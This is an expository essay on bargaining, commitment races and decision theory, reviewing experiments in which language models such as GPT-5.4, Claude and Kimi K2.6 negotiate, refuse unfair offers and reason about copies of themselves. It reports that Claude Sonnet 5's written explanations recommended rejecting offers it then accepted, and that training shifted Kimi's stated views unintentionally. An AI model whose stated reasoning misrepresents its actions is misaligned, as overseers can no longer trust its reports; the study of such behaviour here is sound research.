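If both players care only about points, we can find the opening offer by working backwards from the last stage. In the third stage, the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to it by then. So in the second stage, the second player must offer the first player 60 points, which would also be worth 36. That leaves the second player 40 points, worth 16 to it by then, so the first player can open by offering 16. Only one participant offered exactly 16, and only one offered less.

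In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.4's earnings could go to a person. Each participant had an even chance of being paid what a GPT-5.4 agent in the same role had earned against someone else. The results were as follows:

| | Person and person | Person and GPT-5.4 | Person and GPT-5.4, whose earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
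| Even splits among 130 such offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 almost always opened with an offer of 40. People could not gain by refusing, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them in the next stage. About one in seven refused anyway. A habit of refusing unequal offers, or a dislike of them, is a more plausible explanation than deterrence or revenge, because the model would not remember the refusal and its points were worth nothing to anyone.

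Nearly everyone accepted unfair demands once the model's earnings might go to a person. This change made GPT-5.4 no easier or harder to deter, so people who refused in order to deter it would have had no reason to start accepting. Fu and colleagues think people accepted because a refusal could now hurt someone else. To avoid hinting at how participants should behave, the researchers had told them only that their own payment might depend on an agent's earnings, but most participants said afterwards that they had understood the rule.

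Unfair demands were still profitable despite these refusals. A first player that demands 60 points and succeeds 86 per cent of the time gets about 52 points on average, compared with 50 from an even split, even if it gets nothing after a refusal.

Other experiments that Fu and colleagues review give mixed results on whether people treat machines differently from humans. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found that people in a one-shot Ultimatum game did not distinguish strongly between human and algorithmic opponents. In a repeated version, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

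### What GPT-5.4 refused

Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 without human partners. They gave it every opening offer from 0 to 100 points, 100 times each, and recorded how often it accepted. When it refused, it usually proposed to give the first player 60 points, which would be worth 36 to that player by then. If we assume that the first player always accepts this counteroffer, we can calculate what each opening offer is worth:

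| Points offered to GPT-5.4 | Chance that it accepts | First player expects |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | About 50 |

A well-informed opponent would therefore offer GPT-5.4 about 38 points. The model refuses lower offers too often, and higher offers give away points for no benefit. Its refusals work much like a fair-demand policy, except that they protect a share of about 38 points instead of 50.

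After these refusals, a typical counteroffer left GPT-5.4 with 40 points that were worth only 16, less than the 24 or 30 it had turned down. In the sessions with people, it lost points this way in 40 of its 41 refusals.

GPT-5.4's behaviour may not have been based on any idea of fairness. When the researchers asked it to explain its opening offers, its answers mostly referred to the losses from delay and the other player's reasons to accept early, and rarely mentioned equality. An offer of 40 is also strategically useful in this game, because the second player cannot gain by refusing it. And since delay hurts the second player more, 50 points each is not obviously the only symmetric division. Whatever produced GPT-5.4's behaviour, two copies would almost always agree, because it usually offers 40 and nearly always accepts 39 or more.

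### Equal numbers and unequal gains

People also tend towards equal exchanges when they cannot see what the other side gains. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in each game, and earned a bonus equal to the increase in the value of their chips. They made about 12 dollars on average, including a fixed payment of 4 dollars.

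The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' values and update the estimates after every trade or refusal. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in versions from May 2024. The three kinds of player bargained very differently:

- People tended to ask for about as many chips as they gave.
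- The language models often gave more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and more often proposed trades that would leave them worse off. Other models usually accepted.
- The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the others often refused.

Two players who trade equal numbers of chips can gain unequal amounts. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to each player, while a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the first and 90 cents to the second. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. If the blue chip were worth only 55 cents to the second player, the second would gain just 5 cents. Neither player can see the other's gain, so they rely on the number of chips traded, which both can see. A shared standard like this can prevent disputes over what is fair, even when it divides the gains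 very unevenly.

The Bayesian agents earned the most as a group, with 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o earned between 54 and 69 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42 and 45 per cent. The Bayesian agents accepted any trade that left them better off and demanded as much as they expected others to accept. They resembled the agents whom Kokotajlo calls both cowards and bullies, but they did not end up in ruinous conflict. In this game a refusal used up one of the nine turns, and no player could bind itself to a demand, so we cannot infer from these results how the agents would do in a commitment race.

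People, models and Bayesian agents never traded with one another in this study. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who knew they were facing a generous model might demand more from it. The participants in Osaka did offer less to GPT-5.4 than to each other, though they had overestimated how much it would offer them.

### Whether models from different developers make compatible demands

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) contains the largest set of matches between different models. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek R1, played each other in every possible pair, five times per game. The other nine, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies,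 once each.

In the simple demand game, played for 100 tokens, the 16 models that played each other had average demands of between 32 and 51 tokens. Most pairs therefore had compatible demands on average, and only two models near the top of the range would have asked for more than 100 between them. Averages can hide variation, however. A model that asks for 40 half the time and 60 the other half averages 50, but two such models ask for more than 100 between them a quarter of the time.

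Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 tokens, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Two models that each ask for 35 tokens waste the other 30. A counterpart who knows that a model always asks for 35 can also safely ask for 65, which is compatible with the model's demand but unfair. The game has no separate step for refusing an unfair demand, so a player can make one fail only by holding to a high enough demand of its own, such as 50. Models that ask for less avoid conflict by leaving room for unfair demands, so they resemble Skyrms's modest players more than fair-demand agents.

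As proposers in the Ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, similar to what people offer. Again, OpenAI's newest models offered less.

Affonso's results also support DiGiovanni's distinction between collective action problems and bargaining problems. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But models that cooperated more did not demand less when there was something to divide, so we cannot infer from a model's cooperation that its demands will be modest.

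These models had nothing at stake, and none could commit to a demand and prove to its opponent that it had. If a model that asks for 40 tokens in a text exercise could commit first in a negotiation that mattered, it might ask for much more, or its developer might instruct it to.

### Stronger models and firmer demands

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that as language models became more capable, they produced larger joint gains, but the stronger ones also extracted more from weaker ones. The study included more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Differences in ability mattered less in the treaty game than in the other two.

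This is evidence against the idea that capable agents will make fair demands of everyone. It is weaker evidence about conflict between equals. A strong model may take more from a weak one because the weak one gives in. We cannot tell from this how two strong models would respond if each refused to give in.

More information can also lead to harder bargaining. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) studied price negotiations between models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. When both sides were copies of the same model and had full information, 17 of 30 negotiations included a final offer, and demands increased in 13 of those 17. When they had only coarse information, 5 of 30 negotiations included a final offer, and demands increased in 2 of those 5. The numbers are small, but they fit the argument that knowing what the other side can accept helps an agent demand more as well as reach a deal.

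Language models can know what a negotiating partner wants and still not use that knowledge well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models this information. The models understood it, but it did not reliably improve their results. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. An agent negotiating with such a model can therefore gain by starting with an extreme demand.

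*LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators, both in conversation and with plain numerical offers, and varied which side had more power. People adjusted smoothly to their opponent, while the models took positions at the edge of the range where a deal was possible and held to fixed targets regardless of which side had more power. This is nearly the opposite of the generous trading that Qian and colleagues observed, so models do not have a single bargaining style across settings.

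### How dependable a model's refusals are

How language models respond to unfair offers depends partly on their instructions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models, like people, rejected low offers in the Ultimatum game, unless they were told to act purely as rational maximisers. How closely the models resembled people varied with the model and the wording. A company could therefore make a model accept unfair offers by adding such an instruction, without retraining it.

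*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results, which come from 2,160 supply-chain negotiations with nine models. It advises readers to treat the shares each side obtained as behaviour under a common set of prompts, not as a measure of any built-in bias.

Refusals can also change for reasons unrelated to the offer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers induced sadness or disgust in models before offering them every possible unfair split of various sums. Most models then rejected more offers, as sad or disgusted people do in similar experiments. An agent using the fair-demand rule would have refused at the same rate with or without the induced emotion, because its opponent's payoffs were the same. The researchers add that models may have learned about these effects from their training data, because the Ultimatum game is so well known. A model that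 refuses an unfair offer in a famous game may therefore be repeating what it has read about people, and may not refuse in an unfamiliar negotiation.

A model's stated reasons don't reliably predict what it will do, either. In *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 offers that would have left it worse off, although it knew its own costs and values. In 11 of these, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. Sometimes a safeguard blocked the trade and both sides got nothing. A model that argues for refusing and then accepts will not deter anyone who knows how it behaves.

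Public disapproval is unlikely to be the main obstacle to models that refuse unfair demands. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people how appropriate it was to reject offers in the Ultimatum game. They did not judge it less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so.

A bigger difficulty is that behaviour can change when a developer releases a new version. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. He measured cooperation, not refusals, but a bargainer who relies on how one version answered unfair demands would need to test the next one too.

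## Whether agents share a way of deciding

Agents that must commit before they can communicate might still make compatible demands if they all reason the same way. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should demand only a fair share if its counterpart reasons as it does, because the counterpart will make the same decision. The argument is strong for exact copies, but DiGiovanni doubts that it applies to capable agents in general, who may bargain differently even if they accept the same theory of rational choice.

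### Choosing for both sides

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate if they know they reason alike. They will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality.

The same reasoning supports a fair demand. If two copies of an agent divide a pie of 10 and one demands 8, so does the other, and both get nothing. If both demand 4, they waste 2. They do best by demanding 5 each.

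Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and they often test it on Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the problem to compare theories. A transparent box contains a thousand dollars, and an opaque box contains a million dollars or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

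Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always yields a thousand dollars more than taking only the opaque one. For the same reason, a causal reasoner defects against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its choice as evidence. Two thermometers in a room don't affect each other, but anyone who reads one learns roughly what the other shows. Similarly, taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is a sign that it contains the million, and an agent's cooperation is a sign that its copy will cooperate.

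Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2018, relies on logical dependence. Two calculators given 7 times 8 will show the same answer, although neither affects the other, because both carry out the same calculation. An agent that follows this theory asks what the calculation behind its choice should produce, knowing that the result will be the same wherever that calculation runs. If its counterpart runs the same calculation, the agent is choosing for both.

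The dispute continues. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) works through a series of related problems, ending with Newcomb's problem, and concludes that causal decision theory gives the right answer in each.

A causal reasoner can still adopt the fair-demand policy. If others will see its commitment and respond to it, committing has ordinary causal effects, which matter under any decision theory. Decision theories differ on whether to commit when nobody will see the commitment in time to respond.

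### How strong the link must be

Suppose A thinks B will mirror its choice with probability r and will otherwise decide independently. A can demand 5 or 8 from a pie of 10. If B decides independently, A expects it to accept a demand of 5 with probability 0.9 and a demand of 8 with probability 0.8.

If B mirrors A, a demand of 5 gets A 5, and a demand of 8 gets it nothing. If B decides independently, A expects 4.5 from demanding 5 and 6.4 from demanding 8. Overall, A expects 5r + 4.5(1 − r) from the fair demand and 6.4(1 − r) from the unfair one. The fair demand is better when

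r > 1.9 / 6.9,

or about 0.28.

| Chance that B mirrors A | A expects from demanding 5 | A expects from demanding 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 6.40 |
| 0.2 | 4.60 | 5.12 |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 3.20 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 0.64 |

A has more to lose by underestimating the link than by overestimating it. A gives up 5 if it demands 8 when B is certain to mirror it, but 1.90 if it demands 5 when there is no link.

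A worse disagreement outcome strengthens the case for a fair demand. If each side gets −5 instead of 0 when they fail to agree, the threshold falls to about 0.12. The threshold stays below one half however compliant the independent counterparts are, as long as anyone who would accept a high demand would also accept a fair one.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for symmetric games in general. All players start with the same strategy. Each considers switching to a different one, and assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The shared strategy is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, an equilibrium is a strategy that gives each player the best result possible if they all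 act alike.

We can apply this to the first game of Chicken described earlier, in which a crash leaves both drivers with 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver dares with probability

2(1 − b) / 5(1 + b).

Without a link, each driver dares 40 per cent of the time, and they crash 16 per cent of the time. If b is one half, each dares about 13 per cent of the time, and they crash less than 2 per cent of the time. So a moderate link prevents most crashes if both drivers believe in it.

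Larger groups need much stronger links between their members' choices. If each of nine counterparts follows an agent's choice with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all nine do is only 39 per cent.

### Both sides must believe in the link

Suppose A thinks r is 0.5 and demands 5. B accepts only causal reasoning, so it ignores any link between their choices and demands 8, which it expects to yield 6.4. Their demands total 13, so both get nothing unless one gives way. A's belief that B would mirror it did not make B do so.

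The agents can also clash if both believe in the link but disagree about its strength. If A puts r at 0.4 and B puts it at 0.2, A demands 5 and B demands 8, even though both have used the same formula correctly. Their disagreement about r is also a sign that they reason less similarly than A assumed.

DiGiovanni distinguishes a decision theory from a decision procedure. A decision theory specifies which choice is best given an agent's beliefs. A decision procedure also includes how the agent models the situation, which evidence it notices and what shortcuts it takes. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, agents can consult the same theory "as an ideal" and still follow different procedures.

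DiGiovanni argues that no bargaining procedure is best against every opponent, so capable agents may not converge on one, even if they might all find the best way of factoring numbers. Suppose that A learned to bargain among agents who accepted a demand of 8 four times in five, while B's counterparts accepted it only half the time. Both put r at 0.2 and agree about everything else. A expects 5.12 from demanding 8 and 4.60 from demanding 5, so it demands 8. B expects only 3.20 from demanding 8, so it demands 5. They clash when they meet, even though both learned correctly from their own experience.

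More thought might reduce such differences, but agents may enter high-stakes bargaining before they are extremely capable, and a commitment race pushes them to decide sooner. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni adds that even agents with identical procedures may have different evidence when they commit. For example, two copies of the same system may make different demands if they have read different reports about their opponents.

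Some agents may also want to weaken the link between their decisions and their counterparts'. If an agent is confident that its counterpart will concede, it gains by deciding independently and demanding more. DiGiovanni made this point in reply to a commenter who thought agents could simply commit to act as functional decision theory recommends.

Self-knowledge can also weaken the link. Suppose A already knows that it leans towards high demands because it learned among compliant agents. When it demands 8, it learns little more about B, who has a different history. This is what philosophers call the tickle defence, the argument that a choice may tell you nothing new once you know the inclination behind it. DiGiovanni uses it against the claim that everyday life is full of problems like Newcomb's. One proposed example is a job candidate whose bold answers go with a confident manner that impresses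 the interviewer. DiGiovanni thinks that resolving to be bold simply causes the candidate to seem more confident.

### Clusters of similar reasoners

An agent might try to predict its counterpart by asking what it would do in the other's place. This works only if there is one reasonable thing to do, because if the counterpart has several reasonable strategies, the agent may expect the wrong one. The economist David Pearce objected in 1984 that game theorists had assumed there was only one reasonable choice without deriving this from rationality.

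DiGiovanni thinks it is more realistic to picture several clusters of rational agents. Members of a cluster are alike in enough detail to predict each other from similarity alone, but they can't predict outsiders this way. He also doubts that an outsider's past behaviour would be enough to predict it. An agent's earlier choices depended on what it believed about others at the time, and those beliefs may have changed. Its record may also come mostly from dealings with much lower stakes.

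To see how clusters could affect conflict, suppose a population has three clusters, containing 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its agents, who meet at random without knowing each other's cluster. Members of a cluster always mirror each other, so an agent's r is its own cluster's share of the population. With the acceptance rates from the first example, agents in the two larger clusters demand 5, because their r is above 0.28, and those in the smallest demand 8. If nobody gives way, every meeting involving the smallest cluster fails, and these make up 36 per cent of all meetings.

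If agents could recognise their own cluster, there would be more conflict. Each would know that only members of its own cluster will mirror its demand, so it would demand 5 from them and 8 from everyone else. All meetings between clusters, which make up 62 per cent of the total, would then fail. Agents would learn from these failures that outsiders accept high demands less often than expected, but an agent that had already committed itself could not act on this.

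Agents in different clusters might still agree by choosing whatever stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often coordinate on such "focal points". An even split of 10 dollars is an obvious example. Focal points are harder to find when the two sides have different ideas of what is fair.

### What competition and training reward

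If agents who see these links did better than others, competition might make them more common. Defenders of functional decision theory often argue that its followers "win" because they get a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to taking one box, but he doubts that the world generally rewards agents for reasoning this way. A causal reasoner that foresees such a problem can commit to taking one box and get the million too.

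A commenter replied that if causal reasoners keep committing to act like followers of functional decision theory, then functional decision theory has in effect won. DiGiovanni answered that competition rewards an agent for having a useful policy only if others see the policy in time. Suppose an agent expects to gain from a high demand but commits to a fair one, and its counterparts will not see this before making their own commitments. He sees no strong selection for that behaviour, which the fair-demand policy would require in a blind commitment race.

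Some ways of training AI systems discourage the kind of reasoning that leads similar agents to cooperate. DiGiovanni cites an argument by Scott Garrabrant about an evidential reasoner that learns partly by trying random actions. Suppose it starts out cooperating with a similar agent that tries to predict it. Its random defections are unrelated to the prediction, so it gets better results when it defects and learns to defect more often. Its opponent then learns to expect defection, and both end up worse off. Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some assumptions, a common family of learning methods can only settle on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

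*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of this on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers had the model play Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

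This scoring favours defection even though the copies would all do better if they all cooperated. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, the defectors average about 1.07 points and the cooperators about −0.07. If all 16 cooperated, each would average 1, but if one defected instead, it would average 2. Training therefore makes defection more likely.

The change also affected how Kimi discussed decision theory in the abstract. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On a set of 130 questions about its views, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way. The researchers used a very simple setting in which the effect would be easy to observe, and they think commercial developers are unlikely to train models on problems so close to this one. But the experiment shows that training can shift a model's views on decision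 theory without anyone intending it, so models from different developers could end up reasoning differently.

### Updateless agents with different starting points

An updateless agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen beforehand. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, they pay you 1,000 dollars, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 450 dollars on average. After heads, paying loses you 100 dollars and gains you nothing, but an updateless agent still pays because it would have chosen that policy before the toss.

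*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) applies the same reasoning to Chicken. Alice faces a predictor that knows her policy and moves first. If her policy is always to dare, an ordinary predictor swerves and she gets 0, but a "crazy" predictor dares anyway and she gets −10. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, both kinds dare and she gets −1. Always daring is better for her if she thinks the chance of a crazy predictor is below one in ten.

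Instead of the predictor, Alice might face Bob, another updateless agent who reasons about her in the same way. Alice thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Bob will dare regardless, and Bob thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Alice will. Both therefore commit to daring, which makes each the kind of opponent the other thought unlikely, and they crash. If Bob had started with an estimate of 15 per cent, he would have swerved. This is the simultaneous Chicken that DiGiovanni warned of. Two agents that knew they shared both a procedure and a starting point could foresee the crash and choose something else, but agents with different starting points can't be sure of doing so.

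Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) made this a general objection to the hope that superintelligent agents will avoid conflict by being updateless. Yudkowsky replied that Soto had misdescribed the idea. He argued that an updateless agent does not need to fear information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. In his view, learning something could harm the agent only if another agent punished it for learning, and the punisher would lose by doing so.

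Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but said the difficulty was deciding which later actions should depend on what they learn. An agent that lets its demand depend on its counterpart's can avoid a clash but may invite exploitation. No rule settles this for every set of beliefs, so agents who start with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies. He compared this to agents who base their demands on different notions of fairness, and wrote that he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on the same policy or the same notion of fairness.

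Another commenter suggested as a compromise that agents act on everything they work out by reasoning but remain updateless about what they observe, so that thinking clearly would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto doubted that the line between reasoning and observation is sharp. He added that even if every agent drew it in the same place, some might still ignore the results of their own reasoning when this seemed to give them an advantage.

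Soto also questions whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it can beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share for themselves. He accepts that the first ability might grow faster than the second, but says this needs a separate argument.

### When an agent has overlooked something

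An agent that commits early may have overlooked a possibility. In the Chicken example, Alice might never have thought of a crazy predictor until one dared. Macé and colleagues propose that she should then be "open-minded". She works out what prior beliefs she should have held if she had thought of the possibility from the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given those beliefs. If those beliefs give crazy predictors a probability above one in ten, she swerves.

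An ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring, expecting that Alice will then think of crazy predictors and swerve. She could protect herself by refusing to reconsider, but then she would crash whenever the predictor really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by Alice's revised beliefs and immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property.

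Open-mindedness can prevent some clashes over fairness. An agent that insisted on one standard only because it had never thought of another can reconsider when it encounters the other. But the proposal does not specify what prior beliefs an agent should adopt, and others have not settled the matter either. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less tightly than our response to new evidence. Two open-minded agents can therefore think of the same possibility and give it different probabilities. If Alice and Bob both give it a probability below one in ten, they still crash.

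### How language models respond to similarity

Agents could also respond to a measurement of how similar they are. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which each player submits a policy that chooses an action based on a number measuring how different the two players' policies are. A player can cooperate when the number is low and defect when it is high, so it can cooperate with a partner that is not an exact copy of itself. Oesterheld and colleagues assumed that the players could trust this number.

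Kundu and colleagues told nine language models that they were playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma, gave them a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent, and sampled ten decisions at each score. Without a score, eight of the nine almost always defected. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. These six began to cooperate every time at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. In the researchers' theory, cooperation is the only equilibrium in this game at any similarity above 50 per cent.

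Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but never at 100 per cent. Two models that receive the same high score may therefore still act differently.

Most models also failed to take into account what the score was based on. The researchers told them which test it came from, such as a set of moral dilemmas or a series of random coin tosses. Agreement on coin tosses does not help predict how a player will act, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 responded to this difference. Even they sometimes cooperated when the coin-toss or die-roll score was 100 per cent.

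When models judged for themselves how similar they were to another model, they usually gave high ratings after reading its answers and reasoning, even on a test of expert knowledge where the models' answers often differed. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. Ratings fell when the judges saw only the answers, without the reasoning. Models may explain themselves in similar ways and still reach different conclusions.

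Overestimating similarity is more dangerous in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in bargaining. A player that wrongly expects to be mirrored cooperates and lets its opponent exploit it. In the division of 10, the same mistake leads an agent to demand 5. If the agent holds firm, an opponent that faked the similarity can get no more than 5, but the two still clash if the opponent demands 8. In Chicken, which is closer to bargaining, similarity scores mostly affected the models' behaviour when the scores were low.

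Models from different developers are not close to being copies, as the wide range of cooperation rates in Affonso's tests showed.

### What language models think about decision theory

The best models understand these problems well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 407 multiple-choice questions about agents that face accurate predictors or near copies of themselves. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent correctly, while guessing would score 40 per cent. The questions have agreed answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and do not test whether a model can predict what a particular opponent will do.

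Models' preferences also seem to be moving in the same direction. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was correct, both chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. An informal poll in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that all the major models would take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

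This is some evidence that AI systems will converge on a theory rather than be as divided as philosophers. But the models may agree because they learned from the same texts, and further training could change their views, as it did Kimi's. Even if they agree on functional decision theory, they could differ about how likely a counterpart is to mirror them, or how many others will accept a demand of 8.

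Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to a model's views. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* criticises a question about whether an assistant must warn a programmer if it notices that their program will train an AI agent to follow causal decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 said no, which counts as a causal answer, but someone could say no without accepting causal decision theory.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answer. After its training, Kimi answered in 18 of 20 samples that it was irrational to cooperate with a copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that situation, none of Kimi's 20 answers was yes, and its reasoning usually ended in agreement with the forum that cooperation was rational.

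## Counterparts who do not adapt to the policy

If agents do not make decisions in the same way, the fair-demand policy can prevent conflict only by influencing the counterpart. It makes a fair demand the counterpart's best response, but this works only if the counterpart learns of the policy and responds to it. A rigid demander does not respond because it has already committed to demanding more than a fair share, perhaps for the same reason that the fair-demand agent committed to refusing such demands.

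### The same reasoning on both sides

A fair-demand agent keeps to its policy whatever the other side has committed to, because otherwise others could gain by committing first. DiGiovanni objects that a rigid demander can reason in the same way, so each side hopes the other will adapt. If the demander lowers its demand whenever it meets a firm refusal, others will gain by refusing firmly.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10 dollars and get nothing if they disagree. A can hold out for 5 or give way to firm demands. B can ask for 5 or commit to demanding 7.

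If A gives way, it gets 3, because B will demand 7 whether it has committed itself or is taking advantage of A's giving way. If A holds out, it gets 5 from a B that adapts and nothing from a B that has already committed. Holding out is therefore better if A thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to adapt. B is sure of 5 if it asks for 5. If it commits to 7, it gets 7 when A gives way and nothing when A holds out, so committing is better if B thinks A is more than 71 per cent likely to give way.

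Suppose A puts its chance at 70 per cent and B puts its own at 75 per cent. A expects 3.50 from holding out and B expects 5.25 from committing, so both stand firm and both get nothing. Neither has made a mistake in its calculations. The thresholds for other demands are as follows:

| B's possible demand | A holds out if it thinks the chance that B adapts is above | B commits if it thinks the chance that A gives way is above |
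|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 83% |
| 7 | 60% | 71% |
| 9 | 20% | 56% |

B needs more confidence than A in every row, which gives the fair side a modest advantage. Even so, two agents who have never met can easily hold beliefs that lead them to clash.

### Whether only foolish agents get into commitment races

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post on commitment races, Yudkowsky argued instead that such races occur only between agents who will "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. He applies his rule of random refusal to any greedy demand, so nobody gains by committing earlier than he does. He had once refused to believe that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other would have to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommended the same suspicion towards the idea that whoever moves first gets 9 dollars.

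Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. His argument was about agents who look only at the consequences of each choice, which excludes an agent that turns down money to discourage greed. But he was not confident that the first powerful AIs would be so sensible. An expert asked for a theory of rational choice today would probably offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or Nash equilibrium. Developers might build one of these into an AI, or the AI might learn similar habits early on, since they work well when there is nobody to bargain with. The AI might already be in a race by the time it could rewrite itself.

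Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general theory. Dai also found it plausible that the best anyone can do is to race as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to resolve the underlying problem either and had only been describing properties that a solution ought to have.

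Kokotajlo then suggested adding a firm constraint to an otherwise ordinary agent. The agent would check each plan for signs that someone was exploiting it, and reject the plan if it found any. DiGiovanni answered that the constraint protects the agent only from exploiters who adapt. Others might fear losing bargaining power if they compromise, and adopt an equally firm constraint against being fair.

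Another participant suggested that such an opponent might find out what you consider fair and punish you more the further your figure was from its own, so that your best response would be to adopt its figure. Yudkowsky denied that intelligent agents would compete to reason at a higher level than each other. He said he would hold out for 9 dollars against such an opponent, however sophisticated it was. The participant replied that a player who stands firm against someone equally firm also loses money, and asked why most superintelligent agents should share Yudkowsky's view of what not to reward.

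### Being exploited and being harmed

Kokotajlo defended his constraint by pointing out that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. Nobody can exploit a rock, or use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. Such an agent may still suffer, though. If B has committed to demanding 7 dollars and A refuses, B gets nothing from its commitment, but A loses the 3 dollars it could have had.

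DiGiovanni accepted the distinction but thought it made the guarantee less impressive, because an agent that never concedes to bullies almost trivially avoids exploitation, and the hard part is doing so without heavy losses. He added that an agent that carries out a threat for no benefit is not obviously stupid, because the commitment that binds it may have been a good bet when the agent made it.

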